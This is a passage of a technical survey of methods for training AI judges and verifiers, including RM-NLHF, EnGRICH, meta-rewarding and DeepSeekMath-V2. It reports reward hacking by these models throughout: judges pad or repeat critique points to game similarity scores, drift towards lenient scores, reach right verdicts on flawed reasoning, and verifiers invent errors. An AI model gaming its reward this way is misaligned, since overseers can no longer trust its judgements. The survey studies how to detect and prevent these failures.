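Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough. Even so, it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained.

### Right verdicts from bad reasoning

Chen and colleagues illustrate RM-R1's reasoning with two answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage picks answer A for being comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and picks B, partly because it classes some of the symptoms in A, such as vision loss, as untypical. But vision loss is a well-known complication of the disease, because the misshapen cells can block blood vessels in the eye. Label matching still gives the judgement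 full marks, because it checks only the verdict, which is right.

Suppose a judge writes eight judgements of one pair. Four use sound reasoning and reach the right verdict. The other four are guesses, and two of them are right. Label matching gives six judgements a reward of 1 and two a reward of 0, so GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.58 to each right verdict and −1.73 to each wrong one. The two lucky guesses get the same advantage as the four sound judgements.

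Over many pairs, a coin flip earns 0.5 on average and sound reasoning earns close to 1, so label matching does favour sound reasoning, though with a lot of noise. It is less effective at discouraging shortcuts that are usually right. If the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one earns 0.8. Label matching also gives a judge no incentive to improve poor reasons if its verdicts are already right.

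Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is rare because there are so many possible answers. A random guess at a whole number from 0 to 999 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 2 for a choice between two responses. To measure how often right verdicts came with flawed critiques, they used HelpSteer3's human comparisons, which include people's written reasons. They counted a model's critique as flawed if it didn't match the main points of the human one. The share of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

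These figures are roughly what guessing would produce. If every judgement were either sound or a coin flip, a share $(1-a)/a$ of the right verdicts from a judge with accuracy $a$ would be lucky guesses. Gemini was right on 82% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, which gives 22%, and Claude on 80%, which gives 24%. The measured shares are higher, perhaps because some judgements reach the right verdict for reasons the human critic didn't mention.

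### RM-NLHF: rewarding critiques that match a person's

Wang and colleagues add a second reward for the critique. Their method, RM-NLHF (reward modelling from natural language human feedback), has a language model extract the main arguments from the judge's critique $\hat{c}$ and the human critique $h$, leaving out minor quibbles. It then computes their similarity $S(h, \hat{c})$ as an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the judge's points that match a human point and recall $R$ is the share of the human's points that the judge covers.

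If the human makes two points and the judge makes three, one of which matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. With two matches, F1 is 0.8. The critique's "process reward", $R_{\text{process}}$, is 1 if F1 is above one half and 0 otherwise.

The full reward for the judgement is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid,}\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{l} \neq l,\\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if } \hat{l} = l,\end{cases}$$

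where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

This can remove the push towards lucky guesses. Take the eight judgements again with $\lambda = 0.5$, and assume that only the sound ones match the human critique:

| Judgement | Number | Advantage, labels only | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right | 4 | +0.58 | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| Guess, right | 2 | +0.58 | 1.0 | 0 |
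| Guess, wrong | 2 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.63 |

A wrong verdict earns no bonus, however good its critique looks. Wang and colleagues say this is because wrong verdicts almost always come with wrong critiques. When they dropped the rule, agreement with human critiques stopped improving later in training.

They also found that the judge could exploit the process reward. When recall alone measured similarity, the judge wrote far too many critical points, since extra points could not lower its score. With F1, the judge repeated the same point after long training runs, so the researchers had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition.

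Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs have a human critique. For the rest, the researchers' MetaRM network predicts the reward, after learning from the pairs with human critiques to output the value of $R$. If its output is $M$, a right verdict on a pair without a critique earns

$$R' = 1 + \max(0,\, M - 1).$$

An output of 1.3 therefore gives a bonus of 0.3, and an output below 1 gives none. Wrong verdicts still score 0. The judge's critique style changes during training, and a frozen copy of MetaRM gradually became less accurate, so the researchers update MetaRM at every step on new critiques of the human-annotated pairs.

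In one experiment, researchers hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. The updated MetaRM did about as well as using human critiques for all the pairs. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed did worse than label matching alone. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals, since a well-argued judgement would receive a higher reward on one half of the data than on the other.

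On seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the process reward. (The paper gives the first figure as 64.8%, which isn't the average of its seven scores.) The effect on policies looked larger. The researchers used each judge to train a policy for 100 steps, then had four AI models compare the policies' answers. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. Its lead ranged from 5 to 23 points, depending on which AI model compared the answers.

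### EnGRICH: turning critiques into keypoints

*EnGRICH* uses human critiques to learn what a good critique should cover. Its MetaCritic has two parts. A rubric generator reads the prompt and both answers and writes a list of keypoints. A verifier then marks each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of keypoints with each mark, the critique's score is

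$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

If three keypoints match, one is missing and one is incorrect, $q$ is 6/9, or 0.67. If the judge had left out the keypoint it got wrong, $q$ would be 0.75. The reward is $1 + \lambda q$ for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, which is the same rule as RM-NLHF but with partial credit.

EnGRICH also uses the keypoints when every judgement in a group reaches the wrong verdict, because all the rewards are then 0 and the judge learns nothing. It picks one of these judgements and has the judge revise it using the keypoints and marks, but without the reference label. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original. The keypoints may give away which answer is better, so a successful revision doesn't prove that the reasoning has improved. The paper similarly notes that success guarantees only a valid format and the right verdict.

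People supplied critiques for 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs, and another language model turned the critiques into the first set of keypoints. The rubric generator keeps training alongside the judge. Its reward is higher when its keypoints score judgements with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. For pairs with a human critique, it must also rank judgements that share a verdict in the same order as the keypoints from that critique would.

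The researchers also reran RM-NLHF on the same data. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

RM-NLHF has almost no advantage over label matching in this comparison, which weakens the case for its original gain of 1.9 points. But it is a rival method here, and its own developers might have tuned it better.

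Removing parts of EnGRICH suggests that its gain depends on continuing to train the rubric generator and on applying it to the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, where its only guide is the reference labels. Much of the learning after the initial training on human critiques therefore comes from labels. With the rubric generator frozen after that initial training, the 12-billion-parameter judge averaged 66.7%, slightly below plain label matching. Using keypoints only on the pairs with human critiques gave 67.4%, the same as label matching.

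The test on policies used 12-billion-parameter judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow exact instructions. In the other two benchmarks, an AI judge compares answers, and the scores are adjusted for length or style.

| Judge used to train the policy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
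| Label matching | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The IFEval result is the most informative because it doesn't depend on an AI judge's preferences. EnGRICH's policy followed the instructions in 18 more of the 541 prompts than the policy trained with label matching. The label-matching policy did slightly worse than the starting policy. These differences are modest and come from short training runs, and they don't show whether the judge would remain reliable under longer optimisation.

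### AdvancedMathBench: four grades for finding the errors

A judge of proofs can also guess, because it chooses between two verdicts, valid or invalid. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a verifier's findings with notes by experts with PhD-level training in mathematics. The experts read the whole proof, mark the first error that destroys the argument, and list any smaller, repairable errors before it.

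One of their examples is a proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. In step 9, it treats the circle as the shortest curve because it is the only candidate, without showing that a shortest curve exists. That is fatal. Step 5 has a repairable slip over a sign. A language model compares the verifier's report with the expert's notes and gives one of four grades:

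| Verifier's report on this proof | Grade |
|---|---|
| Finds both errors, with no serious false alarms | 1 |
| Finds the gap in step 9 but misses the slip in step 5 | 0.75 |
| Finds only the slip in step 5 | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | 0 |

A verifier that rejects this proof for a bad reason now earns half as much as one that finds both errors. On a valid proof, the grades don't help, because accepting it earns 1 whatever reasoning the verifier gives.

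GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 73.3 out of 100 on flawed proofs under label matching, but only 55.1 under the four grades, or about three-quarters of a mark for each flawed proof it rejected. It often rejected these proofs without fully explaining what was wrong with them.

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier with each kind of reward and tested both on 94 new proofs, scoring only the verdicts. The verifier trained on label matching correctly rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs, and the one trained on the four grades rejected 72.1%. They accepted about the same share of valid proofs, 65.5% and 66.1%. With so few proofs, this is weak evidence that rewarding the right reasons also improves verdicts. Combining the two accuracies gives the verifier trained on grades a score of 69.0. Using more training data and requiring each proof to pass eight separate checks raised that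 score to 82.1, a much larger gain than the one from switching to grades.

The human input is expensive. Training used about 2,000 expert annotations, each of which required someone to follow an advanced proof to the end.

### Is matching a human critique the same as reasoning well?

A human critique records one person's reasons, and someone else may prefer the same answer for different but equally good ones. Under RM-NLHF, a judgement that makes a valid point the human left out gets no credit for it and loses precision. Wang and colleagues also warn that critiques from HelpSteer3 may transfer badly to people from other regions or cultures. Mathematics leaves less room for taste, but experts still miss errors. AdvancedMathBench instructs the grading model to treat the expert's notes as the truth and not to assess the proof again. A verifier that finds a real error the expert overlooked can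 therefore lose marks for a false alarm.

A judge's verdict and critique can also match the human ones even when its reasoning is poor. The judge might pick the longer answer for its length and then write the criticisms that a person would probably make. Comparing its output with the human label and critique can't show whether those criticisms led to the verdict.

Some of the evidence for better critiques is partly circular. EnGRICH's process reward reduced the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%, but "unreliable" means that a critique matched the human one poorly, and training rewarded something close to a good match. A fairer test is whether the critiques help with another task. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same pairs of programs with critiques from different judges, and told it to make only the changes requested in the critiques. With critiques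 from RM-NLHF, 87.2% of the revised programs passed their unit tests, compared with 82.3% for critiques from a judge trained on labels alone. That is a difference of eight programs out of 164, but a critique doesn't have to resemble a human one for the revised program to pass.

### RLAnything: scoring step judgements by the outcome

When a policy works through many steps, such as operating a computer or playing a text game, the final result can take the place of a human label. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, have a judge assess each step $i$ several times. Evaluation $j$ gives $S_{i,j} = 1$ for a good step or −1 for a bad one. The outcome $O$ is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. With $n$ evaluations per step, the step's score is

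$$R_i = O + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_{i,j},$$

which trains the policy. Each evaluation earns $R_i \cdot S_{i,j}$, which trains the judge.

With $\lambda = 1$ and three evaluations, two "good" and one "bad", $R_i$ is 1.33 if the attempt succeeds. Each "good" evaluation then receives 1.33 and the "bad" one receives −1.33. If the attempt fails, $R_i$ is −0.67, so each "good" evaluation receives −0.67 and the "bad" one receives 0.67. The judge therefore loses reward for calling a step good if a later mistake ruins the attempt, even if the step was correct.

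The published algorithm then standardises these rewards across the evaluations of one step, which cancels the size of $R_i$ and leaves only its sign. With $\lambda = 1$, the evaluations can't outweigh the outcome, so the judge in effect learns to match the final result. With $\lambda = 4$ and three evaluations, the majority always outweighs the outcome, so the judge learns to match the majority of its own evaluations. In the text game, the judge with $\lambda = 4$ agreed with a stronger model's assessment of individual steps slightly more often than the judge with $\lambda = 1$ (57.4% against 55.5%), but predicted outcomes less well (60.2% against 62.4%). The same algebra implies that $\lambda = 1/4$ should train the judge exactly as $\lambda = 1$ does, yet the reported agreement was only 51.8%. Unless the code differs from the published algorithm, gaps of a few points here could be noise.

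The paper proves two theorems about this set-up. For the first, let $p_+$ be the probability that an evaluation calls a step from a successful attempt good, and $p_-$ the probability that it calls a step from a failed attempt bad. If $p_+ + p_- > 1$, the average of $n$ evaluations ranks the successful step above the failed one with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-n(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2/4}.$$

This approaches certainty as $n$ grows. With $p_+ = 0.7$ and $p_- = 0.6$, the probability is at least 89% for 100 evaluations. The experiments used three, for which the lower bound is only 6%, although the exact probability is about 65%. The proof also assumes that evaluations err independently. If the judge misreads a step in the same way every time, more evaluations won't correct the error.

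The second theorem shows that very hard or very easy tasks unbalance the judge's training. For example, if a policy fails at a task 99% of the time, a judge that calls every step bad matches nearly every outcome. But its $p_-$ is 1 and its $p_+$ is 0, so it can't tell a successful attempt from a failed one. RLAnything therefore has a language model rewrite tasks that the policy completes less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. Both theorems concern how well the judge predicts outcomes, not whether its reasons are sound.

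In the text game, the policy succeeded at 51.1% of tasks after training with a fixed judge, 55.6% when the judge also learned, and 60.2% when the tasks changed as well. On computer tasks, the figures were 48.3%, 49.6% and 52.1%. The method needs no human critiques or preference labels, but it does need a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. For computer tasks, this is usually a script written by a person for each task. A policy trained only on the improved judge's step scores did better than one trained only on the scripts' results, so a judge that has learned from some tasks might be able to score others that have no script.

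## Scoring judgements with a second judge

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH need a reference label for every training pair, although they can do without a human critique for most of them. A second judge can replace some of those labels. It reads the question, the answer and the judgement, and rates the judgement, so it can work on material that no person has looked at. But its ratings can be wrong too, and a judge trained on them learns to produce whatever judgements score highly.

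### One model in three roles

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* introduced the method in 2024 as an extension of self-rewarding, which Yuan and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. In self-rewarding, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO to prefer its best answer to its worst. The improved model then repeats the process. This process trains the model only to write answers, so its judging may not keep up with its writing. Meta-rewarding adds a third role, meta-judge, in which the same model compares pairs of its own judgements.

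The experiment used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model first learned from answers that people had ranked, which gave it some training as a judge. Later training used no human data. In each of four iterations, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times on a five-point scale. An answer's reward was its average score.

The judge tended to favour long answers, so the researchers used length as well as score to choose each pair of preferred and rejected answers. For example, if the best answer to a prompt averaged 4.8 and the worst 3.8, in the last iteration they treated every answer scoring at least 4.4 as equally good and preferred the shortest. The rejected answer was the longest of those scoring between 3.8 and 4.2. They gave their self-rewarding baseline the same kind of length control.

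### Turning comparisons into training pairs

The judge's own training data came from a separate procedure:

1. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because that is where the judge is least certain.
2. The meta-judge compares every pair of judgements of that answer. It sees the judge's rubric and decides which judgement applies it more accurately. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, and each pair goes in twice, once in each order.
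3. The method converts the wins into an Elo score for each judgement.
4. The judgements with the highest and lowest Elo scores become a preferred and a rejected example for DPO. The method drops the pair if the preferred judgement is too long, since the meta-judge also favours length.

The order matters because the meta-judge may prefer whichever judgement it reads first. To correct for this, the method gives more weight to wins in the less successful position. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the total wins in first and second position, the weights are

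$$\omega_1 = \frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}.$$

If the first judgement wins 60% of the time, a win in first position counts 0.4 and a win in second position counts 0.6. Let $B_{mn}$ be the weighted wins of judgement $m$ over judgement $n$. The Elo scores $\varepsilon$ are then the values that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)}},$$

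which is the Bradley–Terry model again, with judgements in place of answers.

For example, a meta-judge might compare three judgements, A, B and C. It prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, so A and B each get one full win. Between A and C, it picks whichever comes first, so each gets 0.4 of a win. The best-fitting Elo scores are 0.91 for A, 0 for B and −0.91 for C. The model therefore trains to prefer A to C, although they tied in their direct comparison.

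The researchers used these pairs only in the first two iterations. The last two trained the model on answers alone.

### What training the judge added

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 25.5% after the training in judging.

| Iteration | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
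|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Most of the improvement therefore came without any judge training. Meta-rewarding's lead over self-rewarding was under one point after three iterations and reached 3.9 points in the fourth, when neither method was training the judge. A better judge from the earlier iterations could still have helped, but the two methods also used different length settings in the fourth iteration. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, with margins of error of about two points each. Self-rewarding had been slightly ahead one iteration earlier.

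The researchers also tested the judge directly in three ways. For the first column of the table, each judge picked its own best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 compared the two. For the second, the judge scored 170 pairs on which GPT-4 had a consistent preference. The third column gives the judge's agreement with human rankings of answers to 190 prompts.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4, pairs the judge picked | Agreement with GPT-4, pairs GPT-4 picked | Agreement with people |
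|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 55.8% | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Self-rewarding, iteration 4 | 64.4% | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Meta-rewarding, iteration 2 | 61.6% | 55.1% | 66.6% |
| Meta-rewarding, iteration 4 | 64.5% | 57.4% | 63.0% |

Meta-rewarding's final lead over self-rewarding was 0.06 points on pairs that the judges picked themselves and 4.5 points, or about eight pairs out of 170, on GPT-4's pairs. Agreement with people peaked after the second iteration, then fell almost to its starting level. The paper's explanation is that the model's answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test.

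### How the meta-judge went wrong

In the first iteration, when two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time. One round of training raised this to 98%. A rule that compared the two numbers and ignored the reasoning would then have picked nearly the same winners. When the scores were equal, the meta-judge chose the judgement shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%. Presenting each pair in both orders turns such choices into ties, so they do little direct harm, but they also provide no training signal for the judge.

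DPO then trained the judge to give higher scores, because the meta-judge preferred them. When successive versions of the judge scored answers from the original Llama 3, the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two iterations. The answers all came from the same model, so the judge was scoring more leniently. Scores near the maximum leave less room to separate good answers from mediocre ones, and the policy learns only from the differences between scores. Fractional scores such as 4.75 partly offset this, although the judge's instructions called for whole points.

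The judge that agreed best with people had just trained on pairs chosen by the meta-judge with the 98% preference for high scores, so it is hard to attribute the peak in human agreement to accurate meta-judging. The finer scores may have helped, or the peak may be partly luck.

All three roles share one set of parameters, so training the judge also changes the meta-judge, and no outside signal corrects either of them. The paper names the meta-judge's position bias and the judge's drift towards high scores as obstacles to further progress in the third iteration.

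### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the errors a verifier lists

Shao and colleagues based their second judge on expert ratings. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had a language model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. They rewarded their first verifier for the format of its output and for how close its score was to the mathematician's, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score, even if it made up the errors it listed.

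Poorly explained verdicts are common. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on AdvancedMathBench, and the models' scores for judging flawed proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points out of 100 when the scoring counted their reasons as well as their verdicts.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the first verifier's written analyses and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. An analysis gets 0 if every error it lists is unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. If all the errors are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes the proof inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit those errors. The predicted rating became $R_{\text{meta}}$ in the verifier's reward, $R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$.

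The flawed proof about the circle from AdvancedMathBench makes a convenient test case. It has a fatal gap in step 9 and a repairable slip in step 5, so it deserves a score of 0. Here are five made-up analyses of it, all in the right format:

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap in step 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the gap and adds an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
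| Lists only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds only the slip in step 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without $R_{\text{meta}}$, the first three would all earn 1. The last row shows a limit of the meta-verifier. Under its instructions, it checks only the errors an analysis lists, so an analysis that lists none gets full marks even if the proof is obviously wrong. The penalty for missing the gap comes entirely from $R_{\text{score}}$, which depends on a mathematician's score.

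The product also penalizes a verifier less for missing a minor error than for inventing one. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that finds nothing wrong and gives it a 1 receives a reward of 0.5, while one that gives the correct 0.5 because of an invented error receives 0.

After training with the new reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. Some increase was to be expected because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the training reward. The verifier may have learned to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes as well as to stop inventing errors. It could also have raised its average by listing fewer errors, though the unchanged score accuracy suggests that it didn't simply start approving every proof.

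Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but having an expert's notes on the proof made its task easier. When the same model, gpt-oss-120b, worked as a verifier and had to find the errors in flawed proofs without such notes, it scored only 32 out of 100. The 96.7% agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well a meta-verifier works when nobody has marked the proof.

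### Should a bad rating cancel the whole reward?

Multiplying the scores lets a bad rating override a correct verdict. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, use a similar veto but give the second judge a much narrower task. They reward their verifier for correctly labelling a proof as valid or invalid, and a guess is right about half the time. Training therefore sometimes reinforced judgements that repeated phrases, interrupted themselves or jumped to a verdict. In the failed runs they inspected, the verifier often deteriorated badly within 5 to 10 training steps of these habits becoming visible.

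A "fluency judge" looks for such signs, and a judgement that shows them gets no reward, even if its verdict is correct. The judge doesn't check the mathematics, so a well-written analysis of an imaginary error would pass. The 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs. This gain comes from the whole training recipe, which also changes how much weight long and short judgements get.

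Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, object to multiplying scores. Their verifier decides whether an image matches its description and, if it doesn't, marks the error. If the scores for these two tasks are multiplied, the verifier gets no credit for marking the right place unless its verdict is also right. They prove that if verdicts are right with probability $p$, this condition reduces the signal-to-noise ratio of the training signal for marking errors to at most $p$ times what it would otherwise be. At $p = 0.65$, the ratio falls by at least 35%. The loss is greatest for weak verifiers, which have the most to learn about finding errors.

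Their alternative splits the work into two tasks. In the first, the verifier judges every image and is rewarded only for its verdict. In the second, it sees the flawed images again and is rewarded only for where it places the error.

| Verifier | Before training | Scores multiplied | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier, 7B | 65.0% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

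The separate tasks did better with both models, but by less than one point. Separation also removes the protection that Shao and colleagues wanted, because a right answer in the verdict task earns full reward even if it is based on the wrong error. For proofs, where people may rely on the listed errors, the small gain in accuracy doesn't seem worth losing that protection.

Zhang and colleagues also did not use a model as the second judge. Their verifier draws a box around the error, and a rule scores the box by dividing the area where it overlaps a reference box by the total area the two cover. If two 10-by-10 boxes are offset by half their width, they overlap on 50 units and cover 150, which gives a score of 0.33. The alternative was to have a language model compare the verifier's written explanation with a reference explanation. Accuracy was almost identical, at 67.1% with boxes and 67.0%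 with explanations for the larger verifier, but the rule computed each reward about 1,000 times faster. The rule requires reference boxes and errors that have a location, so it can't be used for an error such as a missing case in a proof.

### Labelling proofs without people

DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier has a second use. As the proof generator improves, it writes proofs with subtler errors, and the verifier needs labelled examples of them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling, on the view that checking a listed error is easier than finding one:

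1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports errors, the system produces $m$ meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed error, the label is 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

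Suppose $n = 8$, $m = 5$ and $k = 2$. Five analyses find no errors, one gives a score of 0.5, and two give 0. If at least three of the five meta-verifications confirm each of the two analyses that give 0, the proof's label is 0. If they confirm only one, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert. If they reject all three analyses that report errors, the label is 1.

Analysing each proof several times makes up for a verifier that often misses errors. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a certain error, the chance that at least two out of eight find it is about 74%. Like the first RLAnything theorem, this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If every analysis misses the same error, the meta-verifier can't help, because it only checks errors that an analysis has listed. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier trains on it as an example of a correct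 proof.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues report that, when checked, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

### The proof writer's own reward

The proof generator had a related problem. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 in the generator's reward and the assessment a weight of 0.24.

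If the verifier scores a proof with a minor error at 0.5, the proof contributes $0.76 \times 0.5 = 0.38$. If the generator reports the error and also rates the proof 0.5, it earns the full 0.24 for the assessment, for a total of 0.62. If it rates the proof as perfect, its rating is off by 0.5, so the assessment earns only 0.12 and the total is 0.50. Reporting the error therefore adds 0.12, while fixing it and correctly rating the new proof as perfect would bring the total to 1.00. This gives the generator an incentive to look for errors before it finishes.

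After training, the generator could use this ability to assess and revise its own proofs, which improved over as many as eight attempts. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed 64 separate checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the best proofs, so these results are much stronger evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96. But they test the entire system, with a great deal of computation, and don't isolate the effect of the meta-verifier.

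### What later systems kept

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applied the techniques to a general-purpose model, Speciale, which reached the gold-medal thresholds of the 2025 IMO and China Mathematical Olympiad.

NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IMO kept only some of them. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained one version of their Nemotron model to imitate 414,890 worked examples:

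| Kind of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 |
| Revising a proof | 67,971 |
| Checking a proof | 236,360 |
| Checking an assessment of a proof | 52,016 |

About one example in eight is therefore a meta-verification. The model learns to write these checks by imitating the examples, but no meta-reward scores its judgements. The team trained another version with reinforcement learning, using a reward that mostly follows DeepSeekMath-V2, but set the weight on the generator's self-assessment to zero and the weight on the proof to one. This removes the meta-reward from the generator's reward.

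During the competition, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements from two versions of the model gave it full marks. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own verifier had estimated about 32, and so did a jury of one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that graded the proofs afterwards. The whole difference came from two problems that the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the models share.

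A test on 30 other problems produced a clearer case. The system accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. One of the other two got 0 because it relied on a symmetry that doesn't exist, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. Three Nemotron versions had each judged this proof eight times and given it full marks every time. DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling procedure would have labelled the proof correct based on those 24 judgements.

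### Filtering judgements instead of training on them

A second judge can also be useful if the first never trains on its ratings. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters. It writes its own criteria for each question, criticises the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. Because the criteria vary between attempts, the system can collect many judgements and add up the scores.

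Some of those judgements are bad, so a "meta RM" filters them. This is a discriminative model that scores judgements instead of answers. It learned from judgements that DeepSeek-GRM had written for questions with reference labels, and its task was to predict whether each verdict was right. At the time of use it needs no label. The system keeps the half of the judgements with the highest ratings and adds up only their scores. A made-up case with four judgements of answers X and Y shows the effect:

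| Judgement | Score for X | Score for Y | Meta RM's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Total, all four | 24 | 27 | |
| Total, best two | 15 | 12 | |

Without the filter Y wins, and with it X does.

The average result over four sets of benchmarks was 67.9 with a single judgement. Adding up 8 judgements raised it to 70.6, or 72.0 with the meta RM filter. Adding up 32 gave 71.0, or 72.8 with the filter, so 8 filtered judgements did better than 32 unfiltered ones. Keeping only the top-rated judgement of the 32 gave 71.5 and keeping the top 8 gave 72.7, so the meta RM is better at removing bad judgements than at picking the best one.

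The filter avoids the drift that affected meta-rewarding. DeepSeek-GRM doesn't train on the meta RM's ratings, so it can't learn to exploit them, and a bad rating affects only one decision. But the judge never improves, and the system has to generate many judgements each time. *ScalePRM* (2025) also uses extra computation to check a judgement, but it produces a new judgement instead of a score. It has a language model criticise a step-by-step check of a solution and then merge the criticism into a revised check.

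It's unclear how much the meta RM relies on the reasoning it reads. It is trained to predict whether the verdict is right, and it could do that by assessing the answers itself and favouring the judgements that agree with its assessment. The filter would then work like a vote between two reward models. This would be consistent with the results for 32 judgements, where the filter helped most on questions with checkable answers, raising accuracy from 60.4% to 63.2%. An ordinary discriminative model that Liu and colleagues trained on compatible data reached 66.7% on the same questions without reading any judgements.

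## Scoring a rubric by whether it improves answers

Researchers can test a judgement by acting on it instead of having a meta-judge assess it. If a judge complains that an essay lacks evidence, a model can revise the essay to add evidence, and a scorer can compare the two versions. The complaint earns a high score if the revision is better.

Liang and colleagues use this idea in DUAL RM, which they present as a way out of what they call the "Matryoshka Doll Problem", in which every judge needs another judge to check it. For each question with two answers, the method has five steps:

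1. A generative reward model, the judge, proposes several rubrics, each with a single criterion.
2. For each rubric, the judge compares the two answers and says which is better.
3. The judge revises each answer separately, following the comments in its judgement. Its instructions forbid it to merge the two answers.
4. A discriminative reward model, the scorer, gives a number to each original answer and each revised one.
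5. A formula turns these numbers into a meta-reward for the rubric and its judgement.

Training changes only the judge. The scorer stays fixed.

### Three formulas

Liang and colleagues consider three formulas for the last step. Let the scorer give $s_+$ to the answer the judge prefers and $s_-$ to the other. A hat marks the score after revision.

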